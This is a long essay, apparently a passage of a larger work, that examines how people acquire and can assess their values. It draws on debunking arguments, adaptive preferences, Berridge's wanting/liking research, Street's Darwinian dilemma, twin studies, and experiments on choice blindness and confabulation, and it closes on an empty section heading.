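They call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, finds examples in debates about colour, free will, mathematics and religion. They all move from a claim about what explains an attitude to a negative assessment of it. A debunking argument about a value usually goes like this:

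1. A certain process gave the person this attitude.
2. The process would have done so whether or not the object was worth valuing.
3. So her having the attitude is no evidence that the object is worth valuing.
4. If she has no other grounds for thinking that it is, she should doubt it.

Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that her belief came from the pill should stop trusting that belief until she has checked it, even though Napoleon did lose.

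A common reply is that these arguments confuse the cause of an attitude with its justification, which logicians call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but he was right, and chemists accept the structure because of later evidence. The reply works against anyone who concludes from an attitude's origin that the attitude is mistaken, but not against the argument above, which concludes only that the attitude needs other support.

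Other support is harder to find for values. Anna can't run an experiment to test whether standing is worth more than friendship. On some views, though, she doesn't need to. Kahane points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that debunking arguments based on evolution presuppose objective facts about value. Without such facts, an attitude can't be mistaken. Rafael cares about football because he happened to be in Munich during a tournament. Learning this gives him no belief to withdraw, because he never thought football was worth caring about. On Hume's view, everyone's final desires are like Rafael's interest in football.

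### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes says they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) introduced the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get. Elster was mainly worried about utilitarians who want governments to satisfy people's preferences. By their standard, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, even though he dislikes them only because he can't have them.

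Aesop's fox wrongly decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, but people can stop wanting what they can't have and still get the facts right. A man who fails to get a promotion may tell himself that his superiors are afraid of his ability, which is wishful thinking about the facts. He may instead decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is an adaptive preference. He would probably have decided this however good the job was, so his new opinion is poor evidence of whether the job is worth having.

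Elster does not object to every adjustment. The man might notice that he is miserable and deliberately cultivate an interest in gardening, which his present job leaves him time for. Elster calls this character planning, and compares it to what Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The planner acts on a desire about his own desires, whereas a drive changes the fox's preferences without his noticing. Planners also tend to raise their opinion of what they can have, while people with sour grapes lower their opinion of what they can't. A planner in a mediocre marriage might dwell on his wife's good points rather than on the faults of the women who turned him down.

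People also change their preferences by learning. If a farm worker moves to the city and comes to prefer it, he may have discovered its advantages or merely resigned himself to living there. Elster suggests asking whether he would soon prefer the countryside again if he moved back. If so, he had probably just resigned himself to the city. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, because addiction can also change preferences permanently.

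Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never makes clear what is wrong with sour grapes. Colburn's answer is that they depend on a cause the person must remain unaware of. The fox could hardly say "I dislike these grapes because I can't reach them" and go on disliking them, whereas the gardener can say why he took up gardening and go on enjoying it. Colburn argues that the fault can't be that the process is unconscious, since hardly anyone consciously decides to be hungry. It also can't be that the person's higher-order desires play no part. In an example from Marilyn Friedman, a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wants to be rid of this disobedient preference. If her wish to be obedient wins, she does not seem more in charge of her life.

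Colburn's answer is the most useful one for somebody examining her own values, because she can state the suspected cause and see whether she still has the preference. Luc Bovens offers another sign in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), arguing that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. A man who says that top jobs aren't worth having, but is thrilled when his daughter gets one, probably still thinks they are worth having.

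### The preferences of deprived people

Sour grapes matter more when the person adapting their wants is poor or oppressed. Amartya Sen cites a survey taken in India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. A government that went by how satisfied people were with their health would have treated the men first.

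Martha Nussbaum, who developed Sen's approach, argues that Elster is wrong to fault a preference for how it was formed. A child who stops wanting to fly like a bird has adapted to what is possible, and it does him good. Nussbaum thinks that an adaptation is bad when it leads people to prefer what they shouldn't, and that identifying such cases requires a theory of what people are entitled to. She therefore wants governments to guarantee opportunities for health, education and other central goods, even to people who say they are content without them.

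Critics find it insulting to dismiss what deprived people say they want. Elizabeth Barnes objects that Nussbaum would have to discount the views of disabled people who are happy with their lives. Serene Khader, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, rejects Elster's claim that adaptive preferences are irrational and unconscious. A widow who gives her food to her children may do so knowingly, because she cares more about them than about herself or expects to depend on them when she is old.

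Nussbaum can reply that she would not force anyone to use the opportunities. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, accepts that this respects people's freedom to live by their own convictions. But Terlazzo thinks the state still fails to respect people if it refuses to recognize some of those convictions as valuable.

In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), Jessica Begon removes much of the insult in calling a preference adaptive by separating two charges: that it is a bad guide to the person's own interests, and that it is a bad guide to what society owes her. The widow's contentment may be a sensible response to a situation she can't change, but it is still no reason to give her less medical care. If Begon is right, a government can't use a preference as an excuse once it learns that the person formed it under deprivation. To show that the widow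 herself is irrational, a critic would also have to know what her alternatives were and what else she cared about.

### Wanting without liking

A person may also want something that she neither enjoys nor expects to enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who has studied this for decades, puts "wanting" in quotation marks to mean a pull towards a reward, often triggered by a cue such as the sight of a cigarette packet. This differs from wanting something because one thinks it would be good.

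Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the early experiments. Babies, apes and rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure "liking" from their faces. Most scientists in the 1980s thought the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of it in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating, drinking and pursuing rewards, but they still licked their lips as usual when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system in other rats made them pursue food more without liking it more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about rewards.

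Robinson and Berridge use these results to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to drugs and reminders of them, an effect that can last for years after they quit. Their craving grows even if their enjoyment doesn't. People may not even notice that they want the drug. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more often.

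Rats can be made to seek out painful shocks. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) used a laser to stimulate cells in rats' amygdala whenever the rats came within two centimetres of an electrified rod. Rats in the two groups that responded touched the rod about 14 times a day, getting a shock each time, while control rats touched it fewer than twice a day. These rats even climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. Pleasure from the laser does not easily explain their behaviour, because about 40 per cent of them would not work for the laser alone, yet were attracted to the rod nearly as strongly as the others. When the researchers turned the laser off, the rats largely lost interest in the rod.

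"Wanting" can also come before any experience of liking. *Wanting and liking*, a forum post, describes rats that had learned to retreat from a signal for very salty water. When researchers gave the rats drugs that mimicked a severe lack of salt, the rats approached the signal at once, though they had never tasted salt while short of it. This new attraction would have helped a rat that really lacked salt.

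The experiments show that the effort to get something and the pleasure of getting it can be separated, though they may normally share a cause. Edmund Rolls thinks the two systems are less separate. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that evolution would be economical if whatever makes something a goal explained both the effort and the pleasure.

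This gives people a reason not to treat the strength of a craving as evidence that its object is worth having. It does not follow that they should give up everything they don't enjoy. A man may spend a year nursing his dying father without enjoying any of it, and rightly think he spent it well. The rats' attraction to the rod also falls short of being a value, as does the craving of Lewis's unwilling addict.

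### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) aims a debunking argument at all human values at once. She argues against realists about value, such as Parfit, who think that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes.

People almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Street explains this by natural selection, since creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. She thinks people inherit crude tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than complete moral judgements, and that these tendencies influence what people judge on reflection. If human beings had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's babies, and human ethics would look very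 different.

Realists then have to say whether natural selection had anything to do with the truth about value. If it didn't, Street argues, forming values under its influence is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. A realist might answer that people can correct their values by reflecting. Street replies that people can assess a value only by relying on other values, which evolution also influenced.

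Realists could say instead that evolution favoured people who could recognize what was truly valuable. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. A mother who feels that her baby's crying is a reason to help will help, and the baby is more likely to survive, whether or not there is an objective reason to help. The feeling prompts useful action, like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, so a biologist can explain why it evolved without assuming that it is true.

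Street rejects realism rather than conclude that most human values are mistaken, a conclusion she finds incredible. If what is valuable depends on what people value, it is no coincidence that evolution left them valuing roughly the right things.

The main reply from realists is that a third factor connects evolution with value. David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, by pushing people to value what helped them survive, natural selection also pushed them to value things that really are good. Nobody had to detect the goodness for this to happen. Critics object that Enoch assumes one of the values in dispute. He can answer that people cannot check their eyesight without using their senses either. But scientists can explain how light from a tree affects the eye, and realists have no similar explanation for goodness. Enoch shows that a realist can consistently accept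 evolution, but he does not give a doubter a reason to become a realist.

Louise Hanson questions whether natural selection explains why any particular person holds their moral beliefs, even if it explains why those beliefs are common. Similarly, an audition explains why everyone in a choir can sing in tune, but not why any particular member can. Arjomand (2026), in *Quantification, Predication, and Epistemic Defeat*, replies that natural selection is among the causes of each person's beliefs. This seems right, because people inherit tendencies from ancestors who survived, whereas singers don't inherit their voices from earlier members of the choir.

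### When a debunking argument proves too much

Every value has some cause, so a careless debunker can discredit any value by citing its origin. Peter Singer, for example, has argued that evolution explains away the feeling that people should help those nearby first, but leaves the case for helping strangers intact. Kahane argues that this selective use of evolution is incompatible with Street's argument, which applies to all values. If natural selection discredits the preference for helping those nearby, it also seems to discredit the belief that suffering is bad, which is Singer's reason for helping strangers.

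The problem may also extend beyond values. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard seminar handout, sets out the common response that Street's argument would equally threaten realism about reasons for belief. Giving up that realism would mean accepting that what the evidence supports depends on people's attitudes, which is much harder to accept than the same claim about values. The principle that we should doubt attitudes with the wrong kind of origin might even have such an origin itself, since someone might have come to believe it whether or not it was true.

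A selective argument must also show that the process that produced this value is worse at picking out what is worth valuing than the processes that produced the person's other values. This is often true of sour grapes, since people turn against things they can't have whether those things are good or bad. A critic has to rely on some values of her own to tell the good things from the bad, but she doesn't have to defend all of those values at once.

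### What Anna's father has to do with it

If Anna did get her ambition from her father, she should not count her own feeling that standing matters as independent support for his view. Children pick up many enthusiasms from their parents, and if he had spent his weekends fishing, she might now be neglecting her friends to fish. But he may have been right. If he had tried both ways of living and compared them carefully, Anna could have absorbed a well-founded view from him, just as children learn true things about history from well-read parents.

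Anna should first check whether he really caused her to care about status. If her brother grew up in the same house and has never cared about it, that is a small reason for doubt. She may also have inherited a competitive temperament. Researchers use twin studies to separate the effects of inheritance and upbringing, but the results describe populations and cannot explain why Anna in particular cares about status.

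Next she could find out how her father came by his priorities. Perhaps an aunt remembers that his firm moved him to a new city every two years, and that after the third move he started saying friends were a distraction. In that case his view may have been sour grapes, a response to how hard it was for him to keep friends, and he may have passed it on to a daughter who didn't have that difficulty.

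Anna could ask herself whether she began to think of friendship as overrated before or after her friends stopped calling. She could also write down how much she expects to enjoy each client dinner and, the next morning, how much she did. If she keeps longing for dinners that she neither enjoys nor expects to enjoy, her longing is weak evidence about whether she should go, though she may still have reason to go if she needs the clients.

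She should investigate her affection for her friends in the same way, since she may have got it from her mother. She also has twenty years of her own experience to draw on. If she has seen a careful contract save a family business, she has a reason to value good legal work that doesn't depend on what her father thinks. She may find it harder to think of such a reason for caring about her firm's ranking.

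## Evidence on where values come from

Anna's ambition may have come from her father, but in a different way than she thinks. *Parent–Child Value Similarity* (2020) distinguishes four reasons parents and children may value the same things: parents influence children, children influence parents, they share genes, and they often live in similar surroundings. A father's remarks at breakfast could make his daughter care about standing, but so could the genes she inherited from him, or the surgeons and barristers on the street where he chose to live. Comparing parents with their children can't separate these explanations, so researchers study twins.

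### Comparing identical and fraternal twins

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their genes. In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath asked 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and their parents, how similar they were to people with various goals. For self-direction, or independence in thought and action, the correlation was 0.38 between identical twins and 0.19 between same-sex fraternal twins.

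In the simplest version of the method, researchers divide the differences between children into a part that goes with genes (G), a part that comes from surroundings the twins share (C), and everything else (E). Identical twins have all of G and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of G and all of C:

- G + C = 0.38
- ½G + C = 0.19

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ½G = 0.19, so G = 0.38 and C = 0. The three parts add to 1, which leaves 0.62 for E. On these figures, the heritability of self-direction is 38 per cent, and growing up in the same home did not make the twins any more alike. For hedonism, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.20, so G is 0.10, C is 0.15 and E is 0.75.

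The calculation can also give impossible results. For achievement, the correlation was 0.49 for identical twins and 0.04 for same-sex fraternal twins, which would make heritability 90 per cent and the effect of shared surroundings less than zero. Kandler and his colleagues suggest that some genes have an effect only in particular combinations, which identical twins always share and fraternal twins seldom do. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 132 pairs of same-sex fraternal twins, and the correlation for boy–girl pairs was higher, at 0.20.

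A fuller analysis included the parents. Averaged over eight values, genes accounted for 26 per cent of the differences between children, and influences the twins did not share accounted for 65 per cent. Parents passing on their own values by example or teaching accounted for about 1 per cent, and other surroundings the twins shared, such as common friends, for 7 per cent. Achievement was among the most heritable values, at 47 per cent, while power was 21 per cent heritable. If the same holds for adults, people who share a parent's ambition have usually inherited some of it and learned less of it at home than they think.

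*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. For most values in most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent, and the shared family environment generally had weaker effects. This range leaves out estimates too small to distinguish from zero, such as the one for security in the German study, so it makes values look rather more heritable than the full set of estimates does.

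Genetic differences seem to influence values by middle childhood. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, had 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins sort cartoon pictures of a child doing various things by how important each was to them. Genes accounted for 47 per cent of the differences in self-enhancement, 31 per cent in conservation and 29 per cent in self-transcendence. They accounted for none in openness to change, although Kandler and his colleagues put the heritability of a similar measure at 41 per cent. The Israeli children were younger and took a different test, which could explain the disagreement, but only 62 of the pairs were identical twins, so it may be mostly due to chance.

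The home generally has a weak effect on values, but religion is an exception. Uzefovsky and her colleagues describe a study that followed twins from adolescence into early adulthood. Shared surroundings accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in religious values at first and 37 per cent later, while heritability rose from 29 to 41 per cent. The home may matter more for religion because parents can take a child to church every week more easily than they can make her ambitious.

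### What heritability does not show

Heritability concerns differences between people. If every family in a town taught its children to value honesty, and all succeeded equally well, upbringing would explain none of the differences in how much the children valued it, even though they had all learned to value it at home. In the German study, both parents and children rated power lowest and rated benevolence highly. Parents may well have helped produce this shared pattern, but a twin study would not detect that influence.

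A heritable value can also change. Height is highly heritable, yet average height rose greatly in many countries during the twentieth century because people ate better and had fewer childhood diseases. Similarly, a good school might lead all its pupils to care more about helping others, while those who cared most at the start would still care most at the end.

Genes may also influence values through experience. Suppose a girl hates losing, so her teachers enter her for competitions, where she learns to love winning. Her identical twin would probably get the same treatment, and a twin study would count the effect of the competitions as genetic. Critics of twin studies add that parents may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. To the extent that this makes identical twins' values more similar, the studies overstate heritability.

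The remaining part, which researchers call the non-shared environment, includes everything that makes two children from one home differ, not just their own choices. One twin may have a different best friend, spend a winter in hospital, or feel threatened by something her sister takes as a joke. This part also includes mistakes in filling in the questionnaire. When Kandler and his colleagues corrected for unreliable answers, the average share of the non-shared environment fell from 65 to 50 per cent.

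A choice could fall under any of the three headings. If twin sisters both think hard about how to live and decide to put other people first because they share a gentle temperament, their agreement will be counted as genetic. If they agree because the same grandmother inspired them both, it will be counted as an effect of shared surroundings. Their choices will add to the non-shared part only if they decide differently. The figures could therefore be the same whether or not Sartre was right about choice. They fit Strawson's claim that people begin with a character they did not choose, but his argument does not depend on how much of that character is genetic.

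### How much adults' values change

Values can be stable in two senses. Rank-order stability means people who care more than others about something still do years later. Mean-level stability means the group's average stays the same. If a flood increased every villager's concern for security by the same amount, the average would rise but the rank order would not change.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020 (*Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, 2022). The correlation between how important people considered a value in 2008 and in 2020 averaged 0.44. It was only 0.53 between surveys one to three years apart, so much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is probably due to inconsistent answers rather than changed values. The correlation between the order in which each person ranked nine values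 in 2008 and in 2020 averaged 0.61. It was lowest, at 0.48, for the youngest generation.

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 groups of adults whose values researchers had measured at least twice, found moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing events. Average changes were small and rarely went in the direction that theories predicted.

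On average, older people care more about security and tradition, and less about excitement and success. This could be because people's values change with age, or because older people grew up at a different time. Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, analysed data from 80,814 people who took an online quiz to find out which Star Wars character they resembled. Older respondents were more concerned with security, but a survey that questions each person once can't show which explanation is right.

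People's values seem to depend partly on their generation and partly on their age. In the Dutch data, the youngest generation valued pleasure more than their elders did and continued to for 12 years, which suggests a difference between generations. But they also came to care more about security and less about excitement as they got older. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, studied 10,860 participants from the same survey, including people who had missed some rounds. They too found that adults' values changed, especially among the young, and that people became more concerned with others in mid-adulthood.

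Values mostly change gradually. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) tracked 242 German peace activists and sympathizers from their late twenties to their mid-forties. More than 40 per cent of the variation in their answers was within individuals rather than between them. But steady trends explained only about 3 to 5 per cent of the variation, so most of the change within individuals was fluctuation or measurement error. The clearest trend was that participants came to care more about order, politeness and tradition. A larger, representative German survey also found that such "conservation" values rose with age.

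Children's values change faster than adults'. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 samples with a total of 7,126 children and adolescents. Those who gave similar importance to values that usually conflict, such as conformity and independence, later changed their values more than the others did. Perhaps they noticed the tension and resolved it. Careless answers could also explain some of the result, because a child who ticks boxes without much thought will look incoherent in the first survey and give different answers in the next.

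These studies measure whether people's values changed, but not whether people intended the change. A man who values security as much at sixty as he did at forty may have been unable to stop valuing it, as Frankfurt might suggest, or he may never have wanted to stop. People also choose surroundings that suit the values they already have. Smallenbroek and his colleagues cite a study of English police trainees which suggested that people who already considered certain values important were more likely to develop them further in training. For such trainees, the job strengthened the values that had led them to choose it.

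### War, economic upheaval and education

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies to measure how much values change after events such as wars, emigration and going to university. The table gives the significant results in standard deviations, with the number of samples in brackets. "Time" refers to studies that simply measured people's values again later, or compared age groups.

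| | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War or terrorism | 0.94 (3) | – | – | – |
| Economic upheaval | 0.79 (2) | 0.20 (2) | 0.37 (2) | 0.23 (2) |
| Interventions | – | 0.51 (6) | 0.50 (3) | – |
| Education | 0.32 (9) | 0.31 (11) | 0.29 (11) | 0.23 (10) |
| Emigration | 0.22 (4) | – | 0.20 (3) | 0.21 (3) |
| Time | 0.46 (7) | 0.37 (8) | 0.28 (7) | 0.36 (6) |

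War and economic upheaval had the largest effects, in both cases on conservation values. Interventions designed to change values had medium effects. But the largest figures rest on two or three samples each, and results varied widely between studies. Pop and David estimate that 97.7 per cent of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, which they consider too high for the overall average of 0.33 to mean much.

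The bottom row shows that education and emigration changed values no more than the passage of time did, apart from a negligible difference for education and self-enhancement. A student who becomes more tolerant at university might have become just as tolerant working in a shop. War changed conservation values about twice as much as time did, so its effect is more likely to be real.

Every effect in the table is positive, which is also odd. In Schwartz's model, opposite values conflict, so if conservation rises, openness to change should usually fall. Pop and David looked for change without predicting its direction. Their figures are therefore a better guide to how much values moved than to the direction they moved in.

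Individual studies give more detail on the direction in which values change. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes a study in which young Israelis came to care more about tradition, power and security, and less about benevolence, independence and pleasure, during the 2006 war with Lebanon. In another, Finnish adolescents valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but this soon wore off.

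Nobody in these studies chose the war or the attacks, so the results suggest that people's priorities can shift without their planning it, though they may still have had some say in how they responded. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin propose that values can change automatically, as when a migrant hears a new language every day and gradually absorbs the outlook that goes with it, or through effort, as when something makes a person stop and reconsider. They think that either kind of change will usually fade unless something keeps reinforcing it, and that people can actively decide how important a value is to them. Questionnaires given before and after a war can't show whether values changed automatically or through effort.

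### Coming to like things by association

Psychologists have studied in detail an automatic process called evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like something because they have seen it together with something they already like. For example, *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* (Stahl, Bena and colleagues, 2023) describes how people may like an unfamiliar brand of soda more after seeing it next to a pleasant picture. Brandt thought people acquire many of their basic desires in roughly this way.

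Researchers disagree about whether people can come to like something because it is paired with pleasant things, without being aware of the pairing. In 2001 Michael Olson and Russell Fazio asked students to watch a stream of images and press a key whenever a particular target appeared. Among the other images, one Pokémon character kept appearing with pleasant words and pictures and another with unpleasant ones. The students came to prefer the first character, and the result held when Olson and Fazio left out those who seemed to have noticed the pattern.

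Several laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,478 adults. *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* reports a small effect when the laboratories excluded "aware" participants by the original rule, but the effect disappeared when they used any of three other rules. The effect probably came from people who had noticed the pairings but whom the original rule missed.

Another way to prevent awareness is to show images too briefly for people to see them properly. *Subliminal influence on preferences* (Heycke, Aust and Stahl, 2017) reports two experiments that paired images with sounds. People's liking for an image changed when it stayed on screen for a full second, but not when it only flashed up.

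There is little good evidence that people come to like things through pairings they never notice. But someone can notice a pairing without realizing that it is affecting her. If Anna's father gave her attention mainly when she won prizes, she may have known this as a girl without realizing that it was making prizes more attractive to her. Her ambition could then have formed subconsciously even though she was aware of everything that went into it.

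These experiments show that people can come to like something without choosing to, because the researchers decide which things are paired. They do not show that most likings arise this way, and preferring a Pokémon character is very different from organizing one's life around a career.

### Coming to like what one chose

Choosing may itself change what people like. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each woman choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. They tended to rate the one they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it uncomfortable to have given up something good and reduce the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so good.

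In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings could move apart even if nobody changed her mind. Suppose a woman has always slightly preferred the toaster to the coffee maker, but ratings are imprecise and she happens to give both 6 out of 8. Given a choice between them, she will probably take the toaster. When she rates them again, her answers are likely to be closer to what she really thinks, perhaps 6.5 and 5.5. Her choice only revealed a preference she already had, though it looks as if choosing the toaster made her like it more. When Chen and Risen controlled for this, they found little or no sign that choosing changes preferences.

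Later researchers found ways round the problem. One is to have a comparison group rate everything twice *before* choosing. Their ratings of the things they later choose and reject will also move apart, but the choice can't be the cause. If the ratings move further apart among people who choose after the first rating and before the second, choosing caused the extra shift. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that had corrected for the artefact. Choosing changed preferences by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and there was no evidence that unpublished studies with null results explained the finding.

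Of these designs, this one comes closest to testing whether people make their own values, because the researchers control when a person chooses and can see what follows. The results give voluntarists some support, since part of the preference forms after the choice. They also fit Chang's idea that choosing matters most when neither option is clearly better, because the experiments usually offer people things they rated about equally.

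But the participants choose an object, not a preference. A woman who takes the toaster isn't trying to like toasters more, and she may not notice that she does. Her lower opinion of the coffee maker also resembles the fox's opinion of the grapes, although she could have had the coffee maker and the fox couldn't reach the grapes. Chang claims that committing oneself creates a *reason*, but a change in ratings can't show whether the woman now has more reason to want a toaster or only wants it more.

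Most of these experiments involve choices between small things, such as snacks, pictures or holiday destinations, and it is uncertain whether the effects of many such choices add up to a value. If they do, Anna may have strengthened her ambition every time she was torn between a client dinner and an evening with friends and chose the dinner, without ever choosing to put her standing first.

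## Evidence on how well people know what they value and why

If someone asked Anna why she went to the client dinner on her friend's birthday, she would have an answer, perhaps that the client was about to renew a contract. Brandt and Rand both ask people to reflect on their attitudes, but a person can only reflect on the attitudes she can identify. If Anna's answer is plausible but wrong, she could spend months examining an attitude that wasn't why she went.

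Psychologists say people confabulate when they sincerely explain an attitude or choice by citing something that did not cause it. To detect confabulation, researchers need to know the real cause, so they usually do something to influence people's choices and then ask them why they chose as they did.

### Inferring the causes of one's choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When people explain why they did something, they infer a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. They are often right, but only because their theory about what causes such behaviour happens to be correct. Unlike in Freud's theory of repression, the causes people miss need not be threatening.

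In one experiment, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had made any difference.

In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and said this had made them like him less. But most of those who saw the warm version found the same accent attractive. Apparently, the students who saw the cold version disliked his accent because they disliked him.

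Nisbett and Wilson also tested whether people explain their own reactions with theories that an outsider would share. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. The readers therefore seem to have reported a common-sense theory about what moves people, not something they had observed in themselves.

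People can even be unaware that an attitude has changed, and so have no reason to ask what changed it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, in which a well-prepared student argued with other high-school students about busing children to racially integrate schools. Most of those who had supported busing turned against it. When the researchers asked them to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check, these students on average remembered having opposed busing all along.

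Critics questioned both the experiments and the conclusion. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their participants may have been responding to what they thought the researchers expected. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They had also looked for situations where people would be wrong, so their results cannot show how often people are wrong in everyday life.

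The 1981 article also objects to the comparison with outsiders. Agreement between a reader and an outsider is ambiguous, because the reader may have observed the real cause while the outsider guessed it. But in the Updike experiment both were wrong, so it is hard to see what the readers could have observed.

The stocking study is less convincing. A shopper who says she chose a pair because it felt softest may be describing accurately how it felt to her. It may have felt softest because she came to it last, in which case she knew her reason for choosing it but not why it felt that way.

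### Defending a choice one did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but no programme of experiments was continuing its work. They hoped to build one around an effect they called choice blindness. The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which individuals were affected. In a choice blindness experiment, researchers get a person to explain a choice she did not make, so they can tell when an individual gives a false reason.

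Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent if we include swaps they said afterwards they had suspected. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

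Some people praised features that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so those features could not have caused their choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the woman they had originally chosen, such as liking her smile when the face they were now looking at was solemn. Independent raters found that people explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as the real ones.

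The researchers mention a radical interpretation of the resemblance between false explanations and ordinary ones, that people usually make up the reasons for their ordinary choices too. The resemblance doesn't show this, just as the resemblance between forged and real banknotes doesn't show that most banknotes are forged. People who have often explained truthfully why they like a face will know how to produce a convincing false explanation.

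Choosing between two strangers' faces is also very different from holding a moral conviction. In Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, 160 people in a park in Sweden rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, while others rated statements about current controversies. The first page of the questionnaire had a slip of paper lightly glued to it. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had firmly agreed that the government should be forbidden to conduct large-scale monitoring of email now appeared to have firmly agreed that it should be permitted.

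The researchers reversed two of each person's answers and asked the person to explain them. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed reversals of stronger answers more often, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when they had chosen the very end of the scale. People who said their moral opinions were generally strong were no better at noticing.

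Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried something similar before Sweden's 2010 election. They altered an average of 6.8 answers on a 12-question policy survey, so that each person's total favoured the coalition he or she opposed. The 113 people in this group corrected only 22 per cent of the alterations they discussed. Afterwards, 10 per cent switched their voting intention to the other coalition, and another 19 per cent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. Voting intentions hardly changed in a comparison group with unaltered answers.

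The study's headline figure, that 48 per cent of voters were willing to consider changing sides, is too high because it includes 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after, and 6 per cent who started undecided and then picked a side. About half of those who kept their voting intention cited their ideological identity or past votes. They apparently trusted a long-standing commitment more than policy answers that seemed to contradict it.

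### Whether people really fail to notice

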